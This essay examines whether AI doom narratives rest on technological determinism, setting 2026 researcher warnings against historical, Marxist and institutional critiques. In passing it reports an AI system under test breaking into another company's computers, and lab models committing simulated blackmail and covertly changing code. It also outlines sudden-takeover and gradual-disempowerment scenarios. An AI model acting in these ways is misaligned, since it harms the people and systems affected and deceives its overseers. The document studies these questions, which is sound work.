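# Technological Determinism in AI Doom Narratives and the Materialist and Political-Economy Critiques

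## AI doom narratives and their critics

AI doom narratives are accounts in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) became its best-known statement. A decade ago its adherents were a small group on the edge of the technology industry, but researchers and executives at the leading AI companies now make the same argument in public.

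Critics from several disciplines object that AI doom narratives treat the technology as the main driver of events and overlook the people who pay for it, own it and decide where to use it. They often call this technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it largely shapes society, or both. In their view, investment, competition, ownership and law cause most of the effects that doom narratives attribute to machines.

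### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His statement, reproduced in the CBS News article *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

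Neither man was describing the chatbots of 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outwit humanity. But events that summer had given the public reasons to listen. In July, a system OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News counted more than 1,300 AI company employees who signed a letter that month asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced research.

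Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that it is not an official Anthropic estimate either. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to work out how often they turn on their makers, and Kasirzadeh notes that numerical estimates of this kind rely on subjective probability and on data that are scarce or unreliable for unprecedented events. Hubinger also gave only a lower bound, and his decade runs to 2036 while Coxon's ends around 2030, so the two statements do not cover the same period. Such details are quickly lost in retelling, and a column in The Irish Times attributes the 10% to Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, which shows that other well-informed people share the worry but does not supply the missing data.

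Critics questioned the authority of the people giving the warnings. An essay in Prospect argued that the AI industry had come to set the terms of the debate, and that reporters had assumed the makers of a technology must know best what it will do. In the same essay, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticised how the news media decide who counts as an expert. On this view, they are too ready to believe industry insiders, whether enthusiasts or prophets of doom, and give outside critics only a short slot as sceptics. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction a convenient way to avoid addressing harms already under way, and some critics add that it helps attract investment. These arguments don't imply that AI is safe, and the Prospect essay lists dangers including lost jobs, disinformation,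 energy-hungry data centres and the power that society's infatuation with AI gives a few companies.

Coxon, who wrote the best-known doom warning of the year, does not fit neatly on one side of this debate, because he explains the danger partly by the powers of future machines and partly by competition between firms, which is the critics' own subject. In September he said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. In November he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the company's stock market debut, at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, and called it "insane" that for-profit companies build this technology. He told AFP that slowing these companies down was now "a political problem", as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports.

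### What the warnings are about

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. Writers in the field distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities comparable to a human's. The distinction may matter less than it seems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that an AI can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

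Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Bostrom's standard illustration is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts all available matter into them, including people, without hating anyone. The example assumes that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to survive and gain resources, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. Researchers have already observed far milder forms of misalignment in laboratories. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes tests in which Anthropic's researchers found advanced models committing simulated blackmail and covertly changing code. These controlled experiments are evidence that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but they are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

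Recursive self-improvement means that AIs make more intelligent AIs, as Coxon puts it in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). A system good enough at AI research helps design a better successor, the successor does the same research faster, and the cycle repeats. Coxon fears that this could squeeze decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. That speed is alarming because it would leave people little time to notice and correct a misaligned system. How fast such a loop would run is conjecture, and chip shortages, electricity shortages or governments could slow it.

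### Sudden takeover and slow loss of control

Doom narratives come in two main kinds, and they differ over how much of the story happens inside the machine.

In accounts of sudden takeover, a misaligned system quickly becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a superintelligence would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more categorical claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assigns dates to the events and sets them within a contest between the United States and China. Kasirzadeh groups these accounts under the "decisive" hypothesis because the catastrophe they describe is abrupt and very large in scale.

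In some accounts, humans lose control slowly, without a decisive event at the start. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, people lose influence over all three, even if no AI system ever plots against anyone. In this account, society may look prosperous for a long time. Kasirzadeh describes a rougher path, which she calls "accumulative", in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

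Kasirzadeh was partly trying to repair a split among people who worry about AI. Hinton said in 2023 that his fears of extinction were different from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If ordinary social harms can add up to a catastrophe, that division matters much less, and someone who studies surveillance or job losses is also studying existential risk. Some critics of technological determinism are dissatisfied even with stories in which firms, voters and governments play such a large part.

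### Three groups of critics

Historians and sociologists of technology hold that people and institutions shape a technology at every stage, by funding, interpreting, adopting and fighting over it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies this tradition to the slow narratives. He takes an image from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through. People make choices about both the invention and its use, and in modern times those who want to go through the door may hire others to open it. Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in Kulveit and Kasirzadeh's scenarios makes matters worse. In them, nobody organises effective resistance, the public never turns against the machines, and society slides towards catastrophe.

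The complaint is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They answer that companies which profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to sway both policy and public opinion, so that each defence weakens the next. That may be too gloomy, but a critic has to answer it with cases in which opposition succeeded under similar pressure. Jedlička argues more convincingly that expectations have effects of their own. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect superintelligence may race towards it, invest in it, march against it or legislate, and so change the future before superintelligence exists. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity". It happened on a small scale in September 2026, when a warning about systems that do not exist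 prompted rival executives to call for a slowdown within a week.

Marxists start from the ownership of machines and the pursuit of profit. In Marx's account, competition forces each firm to keep investing in labour-saving machinery or lose its market to a rival that does, and the gains go to whoever owns the machinery. On this view, the race that Coxon describes is normal behaviour for firms in a capitalist economy, whether they make looms or language models. A looser version of this idea has spread well beyond Marxism. The Irish Times columnist, who does not believe the extinction story, reads it as a metaphor for capitalism and compares the technology industry to a paperclip maximiser with profit as its goal. But a metaphor does not establish causes, so the Marxist argument has to rest on its account of investment and ownership.

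Institutional economists and policy scholars think a technology's effects depend mainly on rules and organisations: competition law, labour's bargaining power, public funding, liability, and the slow process by which firms and public services learn to use a new tool. They therefore expect the same technology to have different results under different rules. Unlike many Marxists, they tend to think that governments can change those results considerably within a market economy. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, warns in Prospect that rules written for an imagined future would neglect "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

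The groups overlap, and all of them can draw on the industry's history. Jedlička notes that the internet began as a US military project, that federal research spending and tax relief contributed to the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and that companies and entrepreneurs who grew rich from that boom later financed OpenAI. This history is good evidence that policy and private wealth determined who built today's AI, and probably when, but it doesn't show whether somebody else would have built it anyway.

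Many critics also doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. The Prospect essay dismisses the usual definitions of AGI as scientifically meaningless. This doubt is separate from the charge of determinism, since someone can expect superintelligence soon and still hold that its owners will decide what it does to everyone else, or think it centuries away but inevitable.

"Technological determinism" therefore covers two claims that need to be tested separately. The development claim is that advanced AI will come whatever people choose. The effects claim is that its main consequences follow from its own properties, whoever builds or owns it. Someone can accept one and reject the other. For example, a campaigner for a ban on superintelligence thinks that people can still refuse to build it, but may also think that it would be equally deadly whoever controlled it. The dispute over the doom narratives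 is about whether each of these claims is true.

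## What technological determinism claims

Both claims are older than AI. In its general form, the development claim holds that technology develops by its own logic, with each invention preparing the next, and that people can speed up or delay this sequence but hardly redirect it. The general effects claim holds that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Writers often treat the two as one claim, but it is possible to accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each of these positions has defenders.

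The French sociologist Jacques Ellul accepted both claims. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that "technique", his term for every method people adopt purely for its efficiency, grows out of its own earlier results and forces politics, work and private life to adapt to it. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that the broad order of inventions is inevitable, but that people choose what form each one takes and how to use it. The medieval historian Lynn White Jr. traced a whole social order to the stirrup, yet he thought societies were free to ignore an invention. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker held that social groups decide both what a device becomes and what it is for.

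| | Technology largely shapes society | Society largely decides what technology does |
|---|---|---|
| Technology develops by its own logic | Ellul | Kelly |
| People steer its development | White | Pinch and Bijker |

Kelly fits least well, because he also thinks technology changes people profoundly. But his combination of views is common outside universities, among politicians and economists who assume a technology is coming and argue about who will benefit.

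### Strong claims, weak claims and fatalism

Effects claims range from the strong claim that a given machine produces the same kind of society wherever people use it to the weak claim that it makes some kinds of society easier to sustain and others harder. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin therefore treat technological and social determinism as the two ends of a continuum.

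Even the strong version differs from fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Oedipus, for example, kills his father despite trying not to. A technological determinist thinks the outcome happens through people's actions. Firms adopt a cheaper process because their rivals have. If they all refused, the process would not spread, but the determinist is confident that they won't all refuse.

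Technological determinism differs from determinism in physics, which holds that the complete state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If physical determinism is true, elections and treaties are as determined as inventions, so it gives no reason to think that technology matters more than politics. A technological determinist can also allow plenty of chance in the details, such as who makes an invention and when.

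The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought that only a view close to the physicist's determinism deserved to be called technological determinism. In his essay in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), he distinguished three senses of the term. In the normative sense, a society has made efficiency and productivity its overriding standards, and its members no longer ask political or ethical questions about machines. In the unintended-consequences sense, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or controls. In the nomological sense (from the Greek word for law), which is the strictest, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow history only one course, whatever people want.

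Bimber rejected the normative sense because it places the cause in people's attitudes rather than in technology. He rejected the unintended-consequences sense because a result can be unforeseen without being inevitable. His own standard is so strict that hardly any serious historian counts as a determinist under it, which makes it useful for showing that someone is not a determinist but less useful for describing what they believe.

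### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) carefully defended the claims that technology follows a fixed sequence and that each stage brings a particular kind of society with it. He started from Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the steam-mill.

Robert Heilbroner thought that technology develops in a sequence, so that a society cannot reach steam power without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, and that technology advances in small steps. Nobody in 1700, for example, tried to extract power from the atom. He also thought that many scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be capable of in 25 or even 50 years.

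He attributed these patterns to two constraints. Inventors cannot get far ahead of the knowledge of their time, and they cannot build what its workshops are unable to make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to get the piston of their steam engine to fit its cylinder. Reliable engines required accurate metalworking, which depended on specialised industries, and those required a large stock of capital that societies accumulated slowly.

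Some of this evidence better supports Heilbroner's opponents. In a footnote he quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways of controlling birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that inventions arrive in an orderly way. But inventions that cluster around a purpose suggest that what people want guides what inventors look for, and 21 means of flying are hard to reconcile with the idea that technology follows a single path.

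The constraints are more persuasive, but they establish only the order in which technologies can appear. They explain why nobody could build a steam engine before there were good ironworkers, but they don't show that a society with good ironworkers will go on to build one. Heilbroner accepted this limit. He applied the sequence only to societies that want to develop productive technology, and he said he had offered grounds for further research, not proof.

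Heilbroner was also cautious about technology's effects on society. Steam-powered factories needed workers to come to a fixed place at fixed hours, and complicated plants needed more supervision than a craftsman's workshop, whoever owned them. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, but it had much the same industrial technology as the capitalist countries, and it too had industrial managers. Heilbroner also repeated Gilfillan's warning against crediting the typewriter with bringing women into offices, since Japan had women office workers but hardly used typewriters. He settled on what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He predicted that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but said nobody could tell whether capitalists or commissars would control society.

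Heilbroner then asked why determinism seems so convincing to people in modern societies. Societies do influence which technologies they get. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, without lasting success. The method succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. But in a market economy nobody decides for society as a whole which inventions to adopt, so people experience the resulting changes as an impersonal force. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, in which societies have released technical change but have only rudimentary means of controlling it. Many critics of AI doom narratives could agree, because this view makes the power of machines depend on institutions and implies that better institutions would reduce that power.

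### How people lose control of a system they built

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner studied the widespread belief that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. He examined how people lose control of technology while still making the decisions, and did not think that machines have a will. One of his explanations was "reverse adaptation", in which organisations adjust their goals to suit the equipment they already have. For example, an electricity company with more power stations than it needs may start campaigning for households to use more electricity.

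Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued in "Technological Momentum", his essay in Smith's collection, that society has most influence over a technological system when the system is young, and is most influenced by it once it is mature. By then engineers have built careers on it, investors have money in it and universities train people to run it. His example was the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which the US government began during the First World War to supply power for making explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it, until it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency that Congress created in 1933.

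A technology with momentum can look autonomous from outside, but the causes of its momentum are social, and people can in principle reverse it. The concept also implies that changing course is easy early in a technology's life, but David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is also when people know least about what the technology will do.

### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker founded the approach known as the social construction of technology with an article in 1984, and the bicycle was their main example. In the 1870s the most popular bicycle in Britain had a huge front wheel and a tiny rear one. Pinch and Bijker objected to treating it as an awkward stage on the way to the modern bicycle, because that view depends on knowing which design later won.

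Pinch and Bijker began by asking which groups cared about the bicycle and what each wanted from it. Young athletic men liked the high wheel because it was fast and took nerve to ride. For many women and older men it was dangerous, and women also had to manage it in long skirts. The groups saw different faults in the same object, which Pinch and Bijker called "interpretive flexibility". Designers who listened to different groups made different bicycles, and many designs competed for years.

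The air-filled tyre shows how such a contest can end. John Dunlop introduced his version in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre ugly. Then riders who used it began to win races, and the sporting cyclists accepted it because it was faster. The groups agreed on one device for different reasons, a result that Pinch and Bijker called closure. In the 1890s the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres became the standard design.

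Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* describes social constructivist models as arguably the most influential in technology studies, and takes from them the lesson that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application to use. The history of the bicycle supports that lesson well, but it is weaker evidence that any design could have won. Speed mattered because racing cyclists were influential, but air tyres were faster than solid rubber ones, and no reinterpretation would have changed that. Most bicycles now share one basic layout.

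### The stirrup

White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) makes a famous claim about a technology's social effects. Stirrups let a horseman clamp a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the galloping animal, with less risk of pushing himself off his horse. White argued that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the stirrup's military value in the 730s, soon after it reached western Europe. Warhorses, armour and training were expensive, so Martel seized Church land and granted it to followers who would fight on horseback. In White's account, this exchange of land for mounted service produced feudalism.

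Historians disputed almost every step of White's argument. In 1963 Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton complained that he had drawn a long chain of deductions from very little evidence. Bernard Bachrach pointed out in 1970 that archaeologists had found stirrups in few Frankish graves of the period, and that Martel's wars involved much siege warfare and fighting on foot. Charging with the lance under the arm seems to have become normal only around the end of the eleventh century, more than 300 years too late to explain Martel's land grants.

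The Anglo-Saxons were also a problem, because they had stirrups but did not develop the same cavalry or social order. White replied that a new device only opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Jedlička takes this image from Roland and uses it against accounts of slow AI catastrophe, so one of the standard sayings against determinism comes from a historian whom others accused of it. With this reply White avoids strong determinism but loses much of his explanation, because he still has to explain why some societies with the stirrup went through the door and others did not.

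Gilfillan's objection to the typewriter story is similar, except that in Japan the effect appeared without the machine. Both cases suggest testing claims about a technology's effects by comparing societies and checking the dates. Writers on war often fail to do this. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, particularly when they describe "revolutions in military affairs" in which new technology supposedly transforms warfare.

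### Why scale matters

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, tried to make determinism respectable again in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). In his typology, it is a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's independence from human direction, its power to shape society, or both. Views can be more or less determinist. Heilbroner and Hughes would both qualify, although neither believed the future was fixed.

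Dafoe also argued that determinists and constructivists may each be right at a different scale. A historian who follows a few inventors for ten years will find quarrels, accidents and abandoned designs, while someone who compares whole societies over thousands of years will find that farming, metalworking and firearms spread across most of the world, regardless of what individual inventors intended. Dafoe attributes the large-scale pattern to economic and military competition, and told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this competition forces people to adopt what technology makes possible.

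Other scholars had noticed the same divide. Brey (2003) observed that technology studies works mostly on small and medium scales, while theories of modernity describe whole societies, and that the two are hard to connect. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, agreed with the constructivists that technical rationality is a part of culture like any other. But he thought nobody could understand modern societies without large concepts such as modernisation and rationalisation, which close case studies tend to leave out.

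Looking at technology over centuries exaggerates determinism somewhat, because the abandoned designs have been forgotten and the successful ones look inevitable. A close study of a workshop can have the opposite effect and exaggerate how much the inventors' choices mattered in the end.

### A term of abuse

Few scholars call themselves technological determinists, and most use the term to dismiss somebody else. One reason, according to Wyatt (2008) in *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, is that the doctrine leaves no room for human choice and "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use". For example, an employer who wants to cut jobs can present the cuts as the unavoidable result of new machines. Dotson (2015) treats determinism as antidemocratic and extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley principle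 that inventors should not need approval to release something new. These are good reasons to be suspicious of people who say that a technology is inevitable, but they are not evidence that it can be stopped, since a claim that serves someone's interests may still be true.

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) argues that critics of technology also tend to think deterministically. For boyd, this means believing that a particular action is bound to produce a particular result. The prediction that social media will destroy democracy is therefore as deterministic as the promise that it will connect the world. Critics have an incentive to make confident predictions, which appeal to funders and make good opinion pieces. Their opponents tend to call them ignorant or hostile to progress rather than deterministic. boyd suggests asking instead how a technology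 changes the likelihood of different futures. A bridge between two cities, for example, makes some ways of living there easier and others harder, but it doesn't determine how people will live.

The label is so loose that it can hide what a person believes. In Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls the US senator Bernie Sanders's view of AI deterministic. In a video lecture of October 2025, Sanders said AI would transform the country and could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs within ten years. But he proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care for everyone. He takes the technology's arrival largely for granted but thinks politics can change its effects, which puts him in the same cell of the table as Kelly.

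Zachary is nonetheless dissatisfied with the scholars who reject determinism. He quotes an essay from about 25 years ago in which Winner complained that constructivists were good at reconstructing past choices but had little to offer on "matters before us right now". Outside the universities, most people still believed that technology was running away from them. Zachary thinks the same is true of AI, and he wants scholars to reexamine how much technological systems limit what people can do.

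### The two claims applied to AI

Taken literally, the claim that advanced AI will come whatever people choose is fatalism, and it is false, because there would be no advanced AI if every engineer stopped work tomorrow. A more defensible version says that people are very unlikely to make the choices that would prevent it, since others would take over from anyone who stopped. Heilbroner's constraints can explain why nobody could have trained a large language model in 1970, but they do not show whether the companies that train them today will go on to build superintelligence.

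Determinism is most plausible for claims about humanity over a long period, such as "some society will build superintelligence eventually." Coxon's fear that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027 concerns a few companies over a little more than a year. On Dafoe's account, particular decisions should matter most at that scale. Evidence for the long-range claim is therefore poor evidence for Coxon's.

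The strong form of the effects claim about AI is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone whether it belonged to a company, a government or a charity. A weak form is that some properties of AI, such as the ease of copying it, make certain results more likely under most owners. Researchers can test weak claims about existing systems by comparing firms and countries that use them under different rules. They can't test the strong claim with the kind of comparison that damaged White's theory of the stirrup, because no society has had a superintelligence, so its defenders have to argue from how such a system would work.

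## Materialism, political economy and Marx's view of machines

Materialism is compatible with technological determinism, although critics of determinism often offer it as the alternative. Materialists explain a society's laws, politics and ideas largely by how its people produce what they live on, which includes the machines they use. Some materialists therefore believe that technology drives history, while others believe that ownership and class conflict drive technology. Karl Marx's writings contain support for both views.

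Marx's theory, historical materialism, rests on a distinction between the forces and the relations of production. The forces are the tools, skills and knowledge that people use to produce things. The relations are the terms of ownership and control under which they produce them. Suppose a weaver who owns her loom falls into debt, sells the loom to a merchant and keeps weaving on it for wages. The sale changes the relations of production but not the forces.

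Marx's most quoted remark on technology comes from *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), his attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. He argued that when people acquire new productive forces, they change their way of producing, and with it all their social relations. "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", he wrote, and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". The hand-mill was a poor example. *Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie, 1984) cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract dues more easily from peasants who used a central watermill.

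Marx set out the theory more fully in 1859, in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He argued that each stage in the development of the productive forces has relations of production appropriate to it, and that these relations are the foundation on which law and politics rest. At first these relations help the productive forces grow, but eventually the forces outgrow them. Property relations then become "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. Marx added that no social order disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

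MacKenzie points out that reading the preface as strong technological determinism requires two assumptions: that "productive forces" means technology, and that these forces develop independently of the relations of production. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, made the first assumption explicitly. But Sayer (1987) observes in *The Violence of Abstraction* that Marx did not define productive forces in the preface. Elsewhere, Marx included workers' skills and knowledge among them. Even Shaw, who defends the determinist reading, conceded in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* that labour power seems to be the most important productive force, which would mean that people make history at least as much as machines do.

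### Cohen's defence of the forces

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the determinist reading its most careful defence in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). His development thesis is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. His primacy thesis is that the level they have reached explains the nature of a society's relations of production far more than the reverse.

Cohen derived the development thesis from facts about people. They live in scarcity, are intelligent enough to find better ways of producing, and are rational enough to adopt and keep them. The primacy thesis was harder to defend, because Marx also thought that relations of production affect the productive forces. Capitalism pushes firms to invent, so it seems odd to explain capitalism by their inventions.

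Cohen's solution was functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, for example, explained the magic rituals of the Trobriand islanders by their effect of reducing fear before dangerous fishing trips. On Cohen's account, the cause of the ritual is the fact that a ritual would calm people in those circumstances. That fact already holds before the ritual, so the cause does not come after its effect, as it would if the calm itself were the cause.

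The same reasoning can explain the rise of capitalism. At the level of early steam power, a society's productive forces would grow faster under capitalist owners and wage labour than under guilds and serfdom, so capitalist relations replace the older ones and last. Capitalism then speeds up invention, but it exists because it suited the productive forces at the level they had reached. Once they have grown so far that capitalism would hold them back, people replace it too.

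Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, reconstruct Cohen's argument as five linked claims. A given level of productive forces is compatible with only some relations of production. Cohen's example is that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computers, because people educated enough to work with them would revolt. The forces tend to develop, so they eventually become incompatible with the existing relations. People then change the relations, because keeping them would mean giving up further reductions in scarcity. Finally, they adopt the relations that best promote further growth. Without this last claim, Cohen could explain why an old order fell but not what replaced it.

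Some Marxists find Cohen's view far too deterministic. An article in Left Voice calls it fatalist, which is the wrong word, since Cohen held that history takes its course because of what rational people are bound to do. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) defends this view.

Cohen also predicted in 1978 that revolutions in countries without a massive economic surplus would end in a return to capitalism. The Soviet Union collapsed 13 years later, which Jacobin treats as dramatic confirmation of historical materialism. The collapse does fit, but the Soviet Union had industrialised quickly without capitalists. Levine and Wright had complained before the collapse that Cohen never directly considered whether some other kind of class society could develop the productive forces too.

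Levine and Wright's main objection is that a class can have an interest in change without having the power to bring it about. It also needs organisation, money and shared ideas, which they call class capacities. Employers can divide workers by race or by type of job, and the law can make it hard for them to act together. If relations of production largely determine these capacities, people may go on living under relations that hold the productive forces back. Cohen had already argued that a class able to make production thrive attracts allies. But he gave no reason why the allies must be strong enough to win, and in the expanded edition of his book he expressed reservations about the traditional theory.

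### Putting relations first

The American historian Robert Brenner argued that property relations determine whether technology advances. In a 1976 article, he compared parts of Europe that had lost much of their population in the Black Death. In much of eastern Europe, lords forced the peasants into serfdom. In France, peasants gained a secure hold on small plots. In England, lords could not restore serfdom but kept most of the land and leased it in large farms to tenants who competed for the leases. These tenants had to cut costs to survive, and in Brenner's view this is why English farming became more productive than farming elsewhere. Peasants who could feed themselves and lords who could extract more from their serfs had much less reason to innovate.

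If Brenner is right, the growth of productive forces is more a result of particular social relations than a human tendency. An article in the socialist magazine Against the Current (1988) makes the same point over a longer period, arguing that technology stood still for centuries among hunter-gatherers, advanced only at times under feudalism, and has advanced continuously under capitalism.

Cohen could accept that relations speed up or slow down growth, since his functional explanation depends on it. The long survival of unproductive relations was a bigger problem for him, because he held that prevailing relations are the best available for their time. A defender might answer that backward relations eventually fall, as when Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, soon after more industrial powers had defeated it in the Crimean War. Historians also dispute Brenner's account of England. Robert Allen,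 for example, found that small farmers had achieved much of the improvement in crop yields before large farms took over.

MacKenzie found a relations-first argument in Marx's *Capital* (1867), where capitalism begins with a change of ownership and no new machines. Merchants took over the looms and spinning wheels of impoverished craftsmen, who went on working as before, often at home. Because many workers did not turn up on Mondays and some stole raw materials, employers gathered them under one roof to watch them, then divided the work into small tasks. A wire might pass through the hands of 72 or even 92 workers before it became a needle. But each task still took some skill, which gave workers a means of resistance. Machines weakened it by taking over the operations that workers had performed with their tools.

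On this account, employers' desire for more control over work came first and shaped the machine. Marx called machinery under capitalism "a means for producing surplus value", the value that workers add beyond what employers pay them. But he was not consistent about the order of causes. In his manuscripts of 1861–63, he still described a revolution in the means of labour that transforms the relations of production.

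Marx's strongest claims about why machines were invented concern strikes. In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, he claimed that from 1825 almost all new inventions came out of conflicts between workers and employers: "After each new strike of any importance, there appeared a new machine." In *Capital* he added that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 to arm capital against workers' revolts. His best example was the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. During a strike in the 1820s, cotton manufacturers asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts to build one so they could do without their highly paid spinners.

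Roberts's machine is good evidence that a labour dispute can direct invention, but "almost all" is an exaggeration. A few lines earlier in the same book, Marx traced the need for machinery to a market that had grown too large for manual labour to supply. The manufacturers also didn't get everything they wanted. The economic historian William Lazonick showed that the men who ran the new mules kept a privileged position and strong unions in Lancashire for decades.

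### Acemoglu and Johnson on who gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies choose the direction of innovation, and that the balance of power determines who makes that choice and who benefits from it. They give power a central role without accepting Marx's theory of history.

They dispute the belief that higher productivity must eventually raise wages. Firms hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can fall even as average output per worker rises. A warehouse that replaces 90 of its 100 workers with robots and ships as many parcels as before has ten times the output per worker, but it may have no use for an eleventh worker. Wages are more likely to rise when a technology creates new tasks for people. Even then, workers may need unions, votes or competition among employers to get a share of the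 gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson support this with about a thousand years of history. In medieval England, better mills and farming methods raised output, but lords and the Church took most of the gains. The cotton gin made planters in the American South rich and expanded slavery. British workers' wages rose little in the first decades of industrialisation and much more later in the nineteenth century, when new industries needed more labour and workers had gained political influence. Acemoglu and Johnson think today's AI companies are making the wrong choice again by concentrating on machines that replace people instead of machines that make people more capable.

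These cases are strong evidence that the same technology can enrich different groups, but weaker evidence that anyone can steer innovation towards useful tools, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a tool will be useful. The spreadsheet, for example, removed much clerical bookkeeping but created work for financial analysts. Testing whether power decides the direction of research requires a case in which engineers built an alternative and then abandoned it.

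### Noble's machine tools

The historian David Noble thought he had found one. After the Second World War, American engineers tried to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. One method was record-playback, which General Electric and others developed in the late 1940s. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. Under the rival method, numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers on punched tape, so the instructions came from an office instead of the workshop. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, proposed numerical control, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

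In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that record-playback was a workable and cheaper system, especially for small firms, and that it lost to numerical control because of who held power. The US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts, so it paid to develop numerical control and then bought the machines for its contractors, which gave manufacturers a guaranteed market. MIT's engineers liked a system they could describe mathematically and that needed little human intervention. Managers had just been through the great strikes of 1945 and 1946 and wanted to take control of the pace of work away from machinists. Noble thought these motives reinforced one another, and he particularly emphasised control over labour.

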